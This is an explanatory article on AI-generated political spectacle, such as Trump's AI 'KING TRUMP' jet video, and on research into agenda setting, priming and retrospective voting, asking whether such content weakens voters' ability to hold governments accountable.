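# AI-generated political spectacle, the public agenda and voter accountability

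## What is AI-generated political spectacle, and how could it weaken accountability?

AI-generated political spectacle means images, video or audio made with generative AI (software that produces new media from a written request) and published for political effect through drama, mockery or glorification. It doesn't have to deceive anyone. Politicians, parties and their supporters in several countries now publish it. One worry is that it distracts voters, even those who don't believe it. A voter who spends the evening on a president's latest AI video may have less time to learn what has happened to prices or hospitals. If enough voters do that, a government might escape blame for bad results or miss out on credit for good ones.

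On 18 October 2025, the day nearly seven million people joined "No Kings" rallies against his agenda, US President Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video on his social network, Truth Social. According to Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025), it showed him in a crown, flying a jet marked "KING TRUMP" and dumping brown sludge on protesters in city streets. The soundtrack was "Danger Zone", from the film *Top Gun*. A watermark credited another account, so Trump was apparently sharing someone else's work. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump posts AI video of himself showering protesters with brown liquid*, one of the people shown under the sludge was a real person, the liberal influencer Harry Sisson, and a White House account reposted the clip with laughing emojis.

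Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, defended the video two days later. "He is using satire to make a point," Johnson said (Schneid and Chow, 2025, *How Trump's Use of AI Videos Is Changing His Political Playbook*, *Time*). Democrats and Loggins condemned the post. Loggins had not given permission for the song and asked why anyone would want their music on something "created with the sole purpose of dividing us". *White House responds to Kenny Loggins' demand it stop using 'Danger Zone'* (Fortune, 2025) reports that when a reporter asked the White House about Loggins, it replied with a still from *Top Gun* and a joke caption. Ezra Levin of Indivisible, one of the groups behind the rallies, saw the video as a sign that the protests had bothered Trump.

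### Kinds of content

Spectacle overlaps with deepfakes and AI slop. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media showing a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The jet video fits that definition, although hardly anyone could have mistaken it for real footage. AI slop is cheap, mass-produced AI content that its audience regards as low in quality, so the label is partly a judgement. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments about "AI slop" and concluded that audiences dispute what the label covers. Some users complained of distorted faces and plots that made no sense, while others defended good AI work against the label. Schneid and Chow describe the jet video as highly produced, which makes it a doubtful case of slop, though an angry viewer might well call it that.

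It helps to sort the material by whether it hides its AI origin. In September 2025 Trump shared, and later deleted, a fake Fox News segment in which he appeared to promote "medbeds", imaginary beds that cure disease, as Tuquero (2025), in *The AI president*, recounts. That clip works only on a viewer who takes it for a real broadcast. Compare the Lego-style videos from Iran that RTÉ's *Slopaganda* describes, in which a toy Trump in a king's crown sweats on a chessboard while a rapper mocks him. Their makers hide nothing. (A disclosure label, meaning a notice telling viewers that content was made or altered with AI, would tell the Fox News viewer something important and the Lego viewer nothing.)

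Content also differs in whether it promotes or attacks. The X account of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, posted an image of Trump wearing a Nobel Peace Prize medal with Netanyahu at his side, which flatters both men. Hours after Johnson defended the jet video, Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman, posted an AI video of feces landing on Johnson's head and called that "satire" too, according to The Independent's *Democrat posts video of poop on Mike Johnson's head*.

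A video can move from one of these categories to another when a different person publishes it. Independent producers made the "Trump Gaza" video, which depicts the Gaza Strip as a luxury resort, as a parody of Trump's rhetoric. After Trump reposted it unchanged, many people read it as an endorsement of his plans for the territory.

### Why attention is the main question

Di Salvo observes in *Made for the feed* that public discussion of AI in politics mostly concerns fakery that fools people. That concern fits the medbed clip, because a fact-checker can tell viewers something they may not know, that Fox News never broadcast the segment. A fact-checker can add almost nothing about the jet video, because viewers already know that the president did not fly over Times Square dropping sewage. *Feed them slop* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of Cultural Studies*, also distinguishes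 deepfakes that pass for reality from content that affects viewers in some other way.

That other way may be through attention. Johnson made the satire remark at a press conference of House Republican leaders on the twentieth day of a government shutdown, and discussing the video took time that he could have spent answering for the shutdown. Researchers call it crowding out when one story loses attention because another takes the limited space or time. It is diversion when a politician publishes something in order to draw attention from an unwelcome story. Tuquero writes that Trump's AI posts, like many of his other provocations, rally supporters and distract the public, and Cayce Myers, a communication professor whom Schneid and Chow interviewed, says that such videos shape the agenda. Both may be right, but neither offers a measurement. The video could even have had the opposite effect,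 because it kept the "No Kings" protests, an unwelcome story for Trump, in the news for several more days.

AI-generated spectacle can still deceive, because viewers who recognise that a picture is fake can still believe a false claim that accompanies it. Trump's most-shared AI post of 2025, up to late October, put a sombrero and a false moustache on the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. The picture was plainly a joke, but the post also falsely claimed that Democrats had shut down the government to give free healthcare to immigrants in the country illegally.

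### An older theory and a newer one

The idea that political drama pulls attention away from actual conditions long predates generative AI. Its classic statement is political scientist Murray Edelman's *Constructing the Political Spectacle* (1988), which rejects the view that citizens learn the facts and react to them rationally. Edelman argues that the public, officials and the press build a spectacle of problems, leaders and enemies out of the news, and that this spectacle reinforces existing inequalities and beliefs.

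In *The Construction of Social Problems as Buttresses of Inequalities* (1987), Edelman argues that people can notice and worry about only so many issues at once, and that issues get attention more for their dramatic appeal than for their severity. When one problem gains attention, others lose it, even if they haven't improved. Riots in American cities, for instance, made headlines until about 1970, then received only minor coverage even though they continued. Edelman's favourite example is foreign threats, because a leader can present them as dangerous to everybody, whereas most domestic troubles hurt only some people.

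He also writes that in 1984, an election year, the Reagan administration focused attention on a small fall in unemployment even though the rate was still higher than when Reagan took office. He slightly overstates this, since by that autumn the official rate was back to roughly its January 1981 level. Even so, the example shows how a government can benefit from choosing which number people look at, without saying anything false about it.

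Edelman's theory only partly supports the worry that spectacle weakens accountability. Edelman thought that people more often sense the usefulness of a distracting problem than consciously exploit it, so his theory predicts crowding out but offers much less insight into deliberate diversion. He also had low expectations of elections. He writes in the book that voting and lobbying bring modest and temporary changes and serve better as "psychological balm" for those who take part. Someone who argues that spectacle damages a working system of reward and punishment therefore accepts Edelman's account of spectacle but disagrees with his view of elections.

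Klincewicz, Alfano and Fard (2025) set out the newer theory in *Slopaganda*, a word they coined for "unwanted AI-generated content" that people spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. Their slides of the same title (Alfano, Klincewicz and Fard, 2026) widened "beliefs" to "beliefs and other attitudes", so the definition also covers content that stirs contempt or loyalty without asserting anything.

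Klincewicz and colleagues argue that generative AI changes the scale, scope and speed of propaganda, and lets propagandists tailor messages to individuals. They say this propaganda works through several psychological mechanisms. People overloaded with information choose what to attend to by features such as threat and emotion, which may not reflect its importance. They also remember negative material better, accept what fits their existing beliefs, and find a statement more believable after hearing it repeatedly. The argument is closest to Edelman's where it holds that a propagandist can amplify true information to redirect attention, and so influence decisions "without deceit".

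Klincewicz and colleagues say that Trump's 2024 AI images suggesting that Taylor Swift had endorsed him do not count as slopaganda. One-off posts of that kind rely on the poster's huge audience, whereas slopaganda relies on producing many items and distributing them to chosen targets. By that test the jet video, taken alone, would not count either. The paper therefore restates Edelman's argument for large volumes of cheap content, but much of the spectacle that worries people consists of occasional posts from very famous accounts. Bortoș (2026), in *Slopaganda*, brings the concept closer to the present question by arguing that slopaganda works more through saturation and exhaustion than through persuasion.

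This work is all theoretical. Edelman argues from historical examples, Klincewicz and colleagues from other researchers' psychology experiments and a few cases, and Bortoș from concepts. None of them measured whether AI content changed what voters paid attention to or how they voted.

### The argument in five links

In research on media and voting, the public agenda is the set of issues that citizens consider most important at a given time. Salience is how prominent an issue is in a person's mind or in the news.

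Agenda setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues people consider important. If news outlets focus on border crossings for a month, more people may name immigration as the country's biggest problem, even if crossings have not risen.

Priming happens when attention to an issue changes how much weight people give it in judging a politician. After that month of border coverage, a voter might judge the president more on immigration and less on prices, without having changed their mind about either.

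Retrospective voting is voting for or against those in office based on their past performance. For example, a voter can reject a government because of a recession without knowing anything about the challenger's plans.

Electoral accountability, the capacity of elections to reward good performance in office and punish bad performance, depends on enough people voting in this way.

Priming could weaken accountability by reducing the weight voters give to a president's performance. Suppose a voter scores a president 2 out of 10 on the economy and 8 out of 10 on fighting spirit. If the economy has 70 percent of the weight, the overall score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8. If the economy's weight falls to 40 percent, the score rises to 5.6, even though the voter's opinion of the economy hasn't changed. Now suppose the voter finds the president's videos disgusting and gives 1 out of 10 for conduct instead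 of 8 for fighting spirit. The same shift in weights lowers the score from 1.7 to 1.4. Spectacle can therefore make performance matter less and still reduce support for the president. Weaker accountability and an advantage for the government are different outcomes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The full argument then needs five things to be true.

1. People produce the content in meaningful amounts. The test is a count, by one rule for all parties, of how many posts and advertisements use AI and what share of political output they make up. PolitiFact's tally of Trump's AI posts is a start. Such counts miss AI use that nobody can detect, and a count of one politician's posts cannot tell us who uses AI most.

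2. Voters see it. This is exposure, the number of people who see a piece of content and how often they see it, as distinct from how much is produced. Platform view counts help, but one person can account for many views. Surveys get at people directly: in YouGov's *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos*, 36 percent of Americans said they had seen the jet video. Some will have met it through news reports, so a good measure has to cover those too.

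3. It displaces government performance from the news or from voters' minds. Spectacle might instead displace sport, celebrity gossip or other spectacle, in which case accountability loses nothing. Researchers would need to track news coverage and the public agenda before and after a post, and to work out what would have happened without it. That is hard if politicians post most when the news is bad. Edelman adds a warning about surveys, which is that naming a problem in the question already brings it to mind. An open question about the most important problem avoids this.

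4. Voters give performance less weight as a result. The best evidence would come from experiments that show spectacle to a random half of the participants and then check whether opinions of, say, the economy predict approval of the government less strongly in that half. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly could look for the same weakening outside the laboratory. A single survey would not be enough, because people who already judge by party loyalty may simply watch more of this content.

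5. Votes change. Here researchers need to compare voters or places that differ in exposure but are otherwise alike, and to look at turnout as well as choice of party. Interviews with the people who make the content, such as those in Taiwan and India, reveal what the makers intended. They cannot establish what voters did.

The main reason to expect a modest effect from any one video is that it must influence voters in several steps, and only some voters go from each step to the next. If 36 percent of voters see the video, a fifth of those think less about the government's record, a quarter of that group then give the record less weight, and a tenth of those vote differently, the video changes fewer than two votes in a thousand. The 36 percent comes from YouGov, and the other figures are invented for illustration. A long run of videos might have a larger effect, or might bore people, as Edelman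 expected of any drama that goes on too long. Even a shift of two votes in a thousand can decide a very close race, which is why Klincewicz and colleagues think small effects are dangerous.

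## How does news coverage change what voters judge a government on?

Researchers were studying how attention shapes political judgement decades before AI-generated video existed. Their findings about ordinary news are the main reason to think that spectacle could affect even voters who know it is fake. American social scientists in the 1940s had feared that propaganda would change minds on a large scale, but they found that it mostly reinforced what people already thought. Some researchers then turned to a subtler kind of influence. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

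### From the news to the public agenda

The first well-known test of Cohen's idea took place in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, interviewed 100 registered voters who had not firmly decided how to vote, because such people seemed most open to campaign news. Each voter named the two or three main things the government should act on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also sorted by issue the political coverage in nine outlets that served these voters, including local newspapers, *Time* and the evening news on two television networks, and compared the amount of coverage each issue received with the number of voters who named it.

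The emphasis the town's voters gave each issue matched the emphasis in the news almost perfectly. The correlation, which would be 1 if the two rose and fell exactly together, was 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because they cover only a handful of issues, such as foreign policy, law and order and civil rights. With so few points, one dominant issue can produce a very high correlation. The figures also compare voters as a group with the news as a whole, so they cannot show whether the people who named crime had read about crime.

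A correlation also does not show the direction of influence. Journalists may cover what readers already worry about, or both may be reacting to the same war and riots. McCombs and Shaw thought these explanations unlikely, since few voters see national politics firsthand and earlier studies had found that journalists and audiences disagree about what is newsworthy. Still, they wrote that their correlations did not prove agenda setting.

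In their count, about 47 percent of the major news items concerned campaign events or analysis of the campaign itself, such as whether a candidate had a chance, while 37 percent concerned issues of any kind. Spectacle can therefore displace much political news without displacing any coverage of policy.

To find the direction of influence, researchers had to change the news themselves. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) reports two experiments in New Haven, Connecticut, one shortly after the 1980 election and the other in February 1981. The researchers paid local residents $20 to come to a university office on four consecutive days and watch what looked like the previous evening's network news. They had edited the tapes, adding real stories from an archive and cutting others. In the first experiment,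 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defence, 18 minutes in all, and 15 people saw none. In the second, one group saw extra stories about defence, one about pollution and one about inflation, with 14 or 15 people in each group. Everyone answered questions about how important various national problems were before the first broadcast and again a day after the last.

In the first experiment, viewers who saw the defence stories moved defence from sixth to second in a ranking of eight national problems. In the second, viewers of defence stories moved it from sixth to fourth, and viewers of pollution stories moved pollution from fifth to second. The comparison groups' rankings stayed the same. Extra news about inflation did not change how important people thought inflation was.

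Iyengar and colleagues found that viewers who recalled more stories did not change their priorities more, although they had expected priorities to change because viewers remembered more facts about the problem. Viewers who listed more objections to the stories increased the importance they gave the problem by less (a correlation of −0.40), and those who objected most were those who knew most about politics. The choice of stories therefore seems to matter more for viewers who know less. It's hard to say how this carries over to mockery, but people probably object a lot to jokes about their own side and hardly at all to jokes about the other.

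These experiments used 72 people in one city and measured effects one day after the last broadcast. Three decades later, King, Schneer and White ran a much larger experiment, reported in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). They persuaded American news outlets, most of them small, to let the researchers decide when certain stories ran. In each of 35 trials, two to five outlets prepared articles on one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly picked one of them for publishing the articles. They then counted Twitter posts about that policy area across the country.

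On the first day, posts in the policy area rose by 19.4 percent. Over the week, the articles produced about 13,000 extra posts, equal to 62.7 percent of an average day's volume or 10.4 percent of the week's. The effect was almost gone by the sixth day. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally, and many of the extra posts came from additional people. The opinions in the posts also shifted 2.3 percentage points toward those in the articles, although this may reflect a change in who chose to post rather than people changing their minds.

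This is good evidence that a few small outlets can change what Americans talk about, at least for a few days. If AI videos fade as fast as articles do, a politician would need a steady supply of them to hold attention. But King and colleagues measured talk on one platform, mostly in weeks they chose for being quiet, and extra talk about one subject does not mean less talk about another, which crowding out would require. The effects they found were about a hundredth the size of the burst of posts that followed a new episode of the television drama *Scandal*, which suggests how hard it is for policy news to compete with entertainment.

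### From the public agenda to judgements of the government

A voter can think an issue important without holding the government to account for it. Priming is the step that connects the two. The earlier example of a voter who scored a president on the economy and on fighting spirit relied on a simple model, in which overall approval is a weighted average of ratings on separate issues:

$$A = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

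Here $r_i$ is the voter's rating of the government's performance on issue $i$, $w_i$ is the weight the voter gives that issue, and the weights add up to 1. Persuasion changes the ratings, while priming changes the weights.

A hypothetical voter rates the government 30 out of 100 on the economy and 60 on security, and gives the two subjects weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Approval is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42. After weeks of security news the weights reverse, and approval becomes 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 48. The government has gained six points, although neither rating has changed. The gain equals the weight that moved (0.2) times the gap between the two ratings (30), so a government rated equally on both subjects would gain nothing from a change of topic.

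The weight on the economy also determines how much approval changes when the economy improves or worsens. If the economy recovers and the voter's rating of it rises from 30 to 50, approval rises by 12 points under the first set of weights but only 8 under the second. In this model, weaker accountability means that approval responds less to economic results.

Real voters don't do this arithmetic, so researchers estimate the weights indirectly, from how closely people's ratings on one issue go along with their overall ratings. Iyengar and colleagues asked participants to rate Jimmy Carter, the president who had just lost the 1980 election, on each issue and overall. They calculated the correlation between each issue rating and the overall rating, allowing for party loyalty.

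| Issue | Viewers whose news stressed the issue | Viewers whose news neglected it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, first experiment | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Defence, second experiment | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation | 0.63 | 0.39 |

All four gaps go in the direction that priming implies. But the groups were tiny, and by Fisher's test, the usual way to compare two correlations, only the defence gap in the second experiment is clearly too large to be due to chance. That result assumes the comparison group was everyone who saw the other two versions. The results for ratings of Carter's competence were less consistent. In the first experiment the gap went in the opposite direction, with a correlation of 0.03 among people who saw the defence stories and 0.58 among those who didn't. The participants were also judging Carter after he had lost re-election, so no vote depended on their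 answers.

Iyengar and Kinder (1987), in *News That Matters*, used further experiments and opinion surveys and again concluded that people give more weight to issues prominent in the news when they judge politicians. Iyengar and colleagues mention follow-up experiments in which this effect, known as priming, was stronger when the stories presented the president as responsible for the problem.

In late 1986 Americans learned that officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the money to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The National Election Study, a large national survey, was questioning voters at the time, which allowed a test outside the laboratory. Krosnick and Kinder (1990), in *Altering the Foundations of Support for the President Through Priming*, compared answers from before and after the disclosure. Afterwards,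 people's views on intervention in Central America counted for more in their judgement of Reagan's performance. As in New Haven, the change was larger among people who knew little about politics. The change in judgements of Reagan's character was smaller.

The Iran-Contra case shows that priming can serve accountability, because news of a secret policy led voters to judge the president more by that policy. Anything that took such a story off the front page would also remove this pressure on the president, though whether a politician can do this on purpose is a separate question.

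### Do voters change their weights, or follow their party?

Lenz (2009) argued in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* that researchers had mistaken a change in voters' opinions for priming. Suppose 100 voters support the government and 100 support the opposition, and few have heard of a proposed trade treaty. When surveyed, 50 people in each camp say they favour it, so opinions on the treaty are unrelated to votes. Then the treaty gets heavy coverage, and people learn that the government backs it and the opposition does not. Now 80 government supporters and 20 opposition supporters favour it. A researcher who sees only the later survey would conclude that voters were judging the government on the treaty. But nobody has changed their vote or their standards; some voters have changed their opinion of the treaty to match their party's position.

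Panel surveys, which question the same people before and after the coverage, can separate the two explanations. If priming is at work, an opposition supporter who liked the treaty from the start should warm to the government as the treaty becomes prominent, whereas if Lenz is right, this person will still vote for the opposition and stop supporting the treaty. Lenz used panel data to reanalyse four cases of supposed priming and found little evidence of it. People learned where the parties stood, and often then adopted their preferred party's position.

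If voters weren't using the treaty to judge the government, a video that pushes the treaty out of the news does little damage to accountability on that subject. Less coverage would still leave fewer people knowing where the parties stand.

Lenz's objection concerns opinions about policy. Hart and Middleton, in *Priming Under Fire*, raise a related problem for ratings of performance, which they call projection. A viewer who sees several stories about defence may rate the president's handling of it according to their general opinion of the president. In the formula, the overall score $A$ then shapes the rating $r$. This would produce the same correlations as priming, so we can't distinguish the two from the New Haven figures. The difference matters because priming makes a president's record on defence count for more, whereas projection only leads people who already like the president to rate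 that record more highly.

Matthews (2017), in *Issue Priming Revisited*, points out that Lenz's panel analyses largely excluded anyone who, in at least one round of interviews, did not report voting or planning to vote for a major party. One would expect these voters to be the easiest to influence. Matthews included them in an analysis of data from six national elections and found clear evidence of issue priming.

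The two results are reasonably consistent. People with a settled party tend to adjust their policy opinions to match it, while people without one are more likely to change what they judge by. This also matches the earlier finding that priming was strongest among those who knew least about politics. Such voters can decide a close election, though some of them may not vote. The evidence for agenda setting is stronger than the evidence for priming, because King and colleagues and Iyengar and colleagues both assigned the news at random and then saw priorities or conversation change.

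Tesler (2015), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, argues that media attention tends to activate attitudes that people hold firmly, such as partisanship and religiosity, which they acquire early in life. When the attention is on an attitude they hold loosely, they tend to change it to fit their existing beliefs.

That rule suggests a more specific worry about AI-generated spectacle, much of which has no policy content. An image of the president in a crown or the Democratic leader in a sombrero mostly invites viewers to feel something about the two sides. Researchers have long allowed for this kind of influence. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field expanded from the prominence of issues to include the attributes of issues and the images of candidates. If Tesler is right, spectacle might lead voters to judge a government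 less on its performance and more on party loyalty, without making any rival issue more prominent.

Another invented example shows what that would do. One voter likes the governing party (90 out of 100) and another dislikes it (10), but both rate the economy at 30. With a weight of 0.6 on the economy and 0.4 on party, their approval is 54 and 22, an average of 38. If the weights reverse, it becomes 66 and 18, an average of 42. Now suppose the economy is doing well and both rate it at 70. The average is 62 under the first weights and 58 under the second. Reversing the weights therefore makes approval depend less on the economy, since the difference between good and bad times shrinks from 24 points to 16. It also widens the gap between the two voters from 32 points to 48. A poll that reported only average approval would show a four-point change but not the wider gap or the weaker link to the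 economy.

### Facts without changed opinions

Recent experiments with a news website suggest that coverage teaches people facts more easily than it changes their views. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a German site that reaches about 45 percent of the country's adult internet users each month. They ran four experiments in 2022 and 2023, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity, each with 3,251 to 4,296 participants. They randomly assigned participants to see true or false news, presented either as ordinary journalism or as sponsored content, which outsiders pay to place.

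True and false stories left people with very different factual knowledge but had about zero effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term. A reader may learn that crime is falling, for example, and still hold the same opinions about crime policy. This result challenges the idea that spectacle matters by keeping facts from voters, since reading the facts did so little to change opinions. Months of coverage could have a larger effect than a single story.

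The experiments do not test priming. Everyone in each experiment read about the same topic, so the results can't show what happens when a topic gets more or less coverage. A news site also differs from a social media feed, where software chooses a different mix of posts for each person and an AI video may appear among personal photos and advertisements. To test priming in a feed, researchers would have to vary how much news about government performance each user was shown, and question the same people before and after.

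### Prices, and other things people see for themselves

The communication researcher Harold Zucker argued in the 1970s that news coverage has less influence on issues that intrude on daily life, which Zucker called "obtrusive", than on issues people know only through the news. Prices are obtrusive for almost everyone, because people notice when bread costs more. A war abroad or corruption in a ministry usually isn't. Many issues are obtrusive only to some people, such as a long wait for surgery, which patients and their families experience directly while everyone else depends on reports.

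The New Haven results on inflation fit Zucker's argument. Participants gave inflation an average importance of 18.5 out of a possible 20 before they had seen any of the altered broadcasts, at a time when American consumer prices were rising by more than 10 percent a year. Eight more stories could hardly have raised the score. This is partly a limit of the scale, and the participants had presumably seen years of news about inflation as well as living through it. Iyengar and colleagues also cite Michael MacKuen, who found that public concern about inflation closely followed media attention to it over two decades, as did concern about Vietnam and civil rights. Coverage and concern both rise when prices do, so that finding doesn't settle how much the coverage contributed.

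If Zucker was right, spectacle should distract voters most from things they cannot check for themselves. A commuter will notice the price of fuel whatever the president posted that morning, but may never hear about a rigged contract if a video takes its place in the news. Voters would then still hold governments accountable for prices, but less so for procurement, foreign policy and the slow decline of services that only a minority uses. The effect would also vary between voters, because people directly hit by a failure would remember it while others forgot it.

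Direct experience tells shoppers that food has become more expensive, but not whether the cause is a tariff, a drought or a war. People mostly rely on the news to connect such problems to the government, and in the follow-up experiments priming was stronger when stories made that connection. Spectacle could therefore weaken accountability for prices by displacing reports that explain who is responsible, even if voters remain aware of the prices.

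The inflation group in New Haven suggests another way this could happen. Extra stories did not make its members more concerned about inflation, but their ratings of Carter on the economy were more closely related to their overall opinion of him (0.63, compared with 0.39 among the others). That difference is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, news can change how much an issue counts in voters' judgment of a president without changing how much they worry about it. A voter who stops seeing news about prices might worry about them as much as before but blame the president for them less. Surveys that ask only for the country's most important problem would record no change.

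## How well do voters reward and punish performance?

If voters rarely punish bad government even when they hear about it, a president avoids little punishment by filling the news with AI videos. The worry that spectacle weakens accountability therefore depends on a much older argument about how well voters judge a government's record.

### Incentives and selection

Elected politicians are to voters roughly what employees are to an employer. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) writes that one person is accountable to another if the first has an understood obligation to act on the other's behalf and the second has the power to punish or reward them for how they do it. Elections can use this power in two ways. The first, which political scientists call sanctioning, gives officeholders a reason to work hard, because they may lose their jobs if results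 are poor. The second, called selection, lets voters replace a bad politician with a better one, which improves government even if no politician changes their behaviour.

*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) sets out the classic model of sanctioning. The model assumes that all politicians are identical and nobody believes campaign promises, so voters look only at results. In each term the officeholder privately learns how favourable conditions are ($\theta$) and then decides how much effort to make ($a$). Voters see only the product, $a\theta$, so they can't tell a lazy government in good times from a hard-working one in bad times. They therefore set a target, $K$, and re-elect the officeholder if performance reaches it.

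An officeholder who wants to stay will do just enough to reach the target, and will give up if that takes more effort than the job is worth. If $E$ is the most effort that staying in office is worth, then

$$a = \frac{K}{\theta} \ \text{ if } \ \theta \ge \frac{K}{E}, \qquad a = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose the target is 20, staying in office is worth 50 units of effort, and conditions can be anything from 0 to 1. When conditions are 0.8, the officeholder needs 25 units of effort to reach the target and makes that effort. When conditions are 0.2, reaching it would take 100 units, so the officeholder does nothing and accepts defeat. The officeholder gives up whenever conditions are below 0.4. If voters set the target too high, officeholders give up too often, and if they set it too low, officeholders can meet it with little effort.

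Ferejohn concluded that voters should always keep the same target. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment with the same title as Ferejohn's paper, found a mistake in his derivation. Voters do better if they become more lenient over time, because the prospect of a lower target later gives the officeholder more reason to keep the job now. In the simplest version of the model, the officeholder's chance of re-election starts at 50 percent and rises towards 68 percent.

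Ferejohn's voters always notice a missed target. Suppose instead that they are sometimes distracted, so they notice only 70 percent of the time and otherwise re-elect the officeholder. Missing the target now loses the officeholder an average of only 0.7 × 50 = 35 units, so the dividing line moves from 0.4 to 20/35, or about 0.57. If all conditions are equally likely, and staying in office is still worth 50, the officeholder reaches the target in 43 percent of terms instead of 60. But voters also miss 30 percent of the failures, so the officeholder still wins re-election 60 percent of the time. The two changes cancel exactly only under these assumptions, but the example shows that distraction could make government worse without changing how often governments lose.

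Ferejohn also considered voters who want different things. An officeholder needs only a majority and can play groups off against each other, since a group that demands too much risks being left out. Voters keep control only if they judge by a shared measure, such as the national economy. If spectacle led people to judge by party loyalty instead, a shared measure would be harder to keep.

Fearon argues that voters mostly care about selecting good politicians. In Ferejohn's model, voters lose nothing by throwing out a politician who performs badly, because the replacement is identical. Once politicians differ in honesty or ability, voters have a reason to keep a talented one who slacked off, so the threat of removal becomes less believable. Voters who are selecting treat a politician's record as evidence about the person. They might treat a video of the president as a fighter pilot the same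 way, which makes selection easier to distort than a simple check on results.

Brazil offers some evidence that the prospect of re-election restrains politicians. Its mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so second-term mayors can't immediately run again. Ferraz and Finan, in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used government audits to compare first- and second-term mayors and found that those who could run again misappropriated 27 percent fewer resources. The difference was larger where people had less access to information, which doesn't fit easily with the view that elections work only when voters are well informed. One possible explanation is that in better-informed places, exposure restrains even mayors who can't run again.

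### Judging the past

Morris Fiorina's *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981) applied these ideas to how ordinary people vote. Fiorina distinguished two reasons for voters to consider past performance. One, from the political scientist V. O. Key, is simply to reward good results and punish bad ones. The other, from the economist Anthony Downs, is to predict what each party would do next, using the past as a fairly reliable guide that takes little effort to use.

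Fiorina also described party loyalty as "a running tally of retrospective evaluations of party promises and performance", a phrase that Bartels (2002) quotes and disputes in *Beyond the Running Tally*. If Fiorina is right, a voter who always supports one party may still be holding governments to account, because decades of good and bad results have shaped that loyalty. Spectacle that made people vote more by party would then do less harm than it seems to. Bartels argues that loyalty also distorts what people think the results were, which would make the tally a record of the voter's party as much as of the government's performance. In 1988, for example, more than half of strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Reagan, although it had fallen from about 13 percent to about 4.

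Economic voting is the best-established kind of retrospective voting. Ferejohn wrote in 1986 that the economy had a major effect on the fate of governments in nearly every country studied. Later work has mostly confirmed this, and has added that people's votes follow their view of the national economy more closely than their own finances, and that the effect is stronger where one party clearly runs the government than where several share responsibility.

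The *Financial Times* calculated in November 2024 that governing parties had lost vote share in all ten developed countries in the ParlGov elections database that held national votes that year, which had never happened in nearly 120 years of records. Britain's Conservatives fell from 44 percent of the vote to 24. The American Democrats lost the presidency even though annual inflation had fallen from a peak of 9.1 percent in June 2022 to below 3 percent by election day. Prices were still about a fifth higher than when Joe Biden took office. Some governing parties outside that group did well, notably Mexico's, whose presidential candidate won about 60 percent of the vote.

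Prices were probably not the only cause, since immigration and long spells in office also hurt some of these governments. But it's hard to believe that so many countries turned against parties of the left and the right in the same year for unrelated reasons. Voters clearly can punish governments for something they notice at the shops. It's less clear whether the governments deserved it, because a pandemic and a war had pushed up prices across the world. The voters in Ferejohn's model would have done the same, since they can't separate a government's effort from the conditions it faces either. These elections are much weaker evidence about whether voters punish failures they can learn of only from the news.

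### Does information change votes?

To find out whether news makes a difference, researchers need places that get more or less of it for reasons unrelated to politics. Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, used the degree of overlap between newspaper markets and congressional districts in the United States, which they called congruence. A newspaper has more reason to write about a representative when nearly all its readers live in that representative's district than when they are spread over several districts.

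The study used data from 1991 to 2002 to estimate that the average newspaper published 170 more stories about a representative in a district with the highest possible congruence than in one with the lowest, according to the University of Chicago's summary, *Local newspapers keep politicians accountable* (2010). Voters in congruent districts were more likely to vote, to know their representative's name and to be willing to rate the representative's work. Their representatives broke with their party more often, spoke up more for local projects at congressional hearings and brought more federal money to their districts.

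District boundaries and newspaper markets are not random, so congruent districts might differ in other ways, for instance because they contain a single close-knit city. Snyder and Strömberg checked this by repeating the analysis with television markets. If close-knit cities explained the results, congruence with television markets should presumably have had similar effects, but it had none of them. That makes newspaper coverage the more likely cause. The changes in representatives' behaviour are especially important here because they reflect the incentive effect, in which politicians who expect coverage work harder before anyone votes.

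Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied how voters respond when they learn about corruption. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and sending in teams of 10 to 15 auditors to check how they had spent federal money. In one town in Bahia the auditors found that the government had paid about 5 million reais for a road worth about 1 million, and it later emerged that the contractor gave the mayor an apartment. The federal government put summaries of the audits on the internet and gave them to the media. Because the lottery decided the timing, Ferraz and Finan could compare 168 towns whose results came out before the October 2004 municipal elections with 205 whose results came out afterwards. All of these towns had mayors who could run again.

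On average the audits made little difference to re-election. Mayors in towns with early results won another term 3.6 percentage points less often, with a margin of error of about 10 points. That average combined rewards for honest mayors with punishment for corrupt ones. Where the auditors found no corruption, about 53 percent of mayors with early results were re-elected, compared with a usual rate of about 40 percent. Where they found three violations, only about 20 percent were. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and reacted to how far the mayor differed from that expectation.

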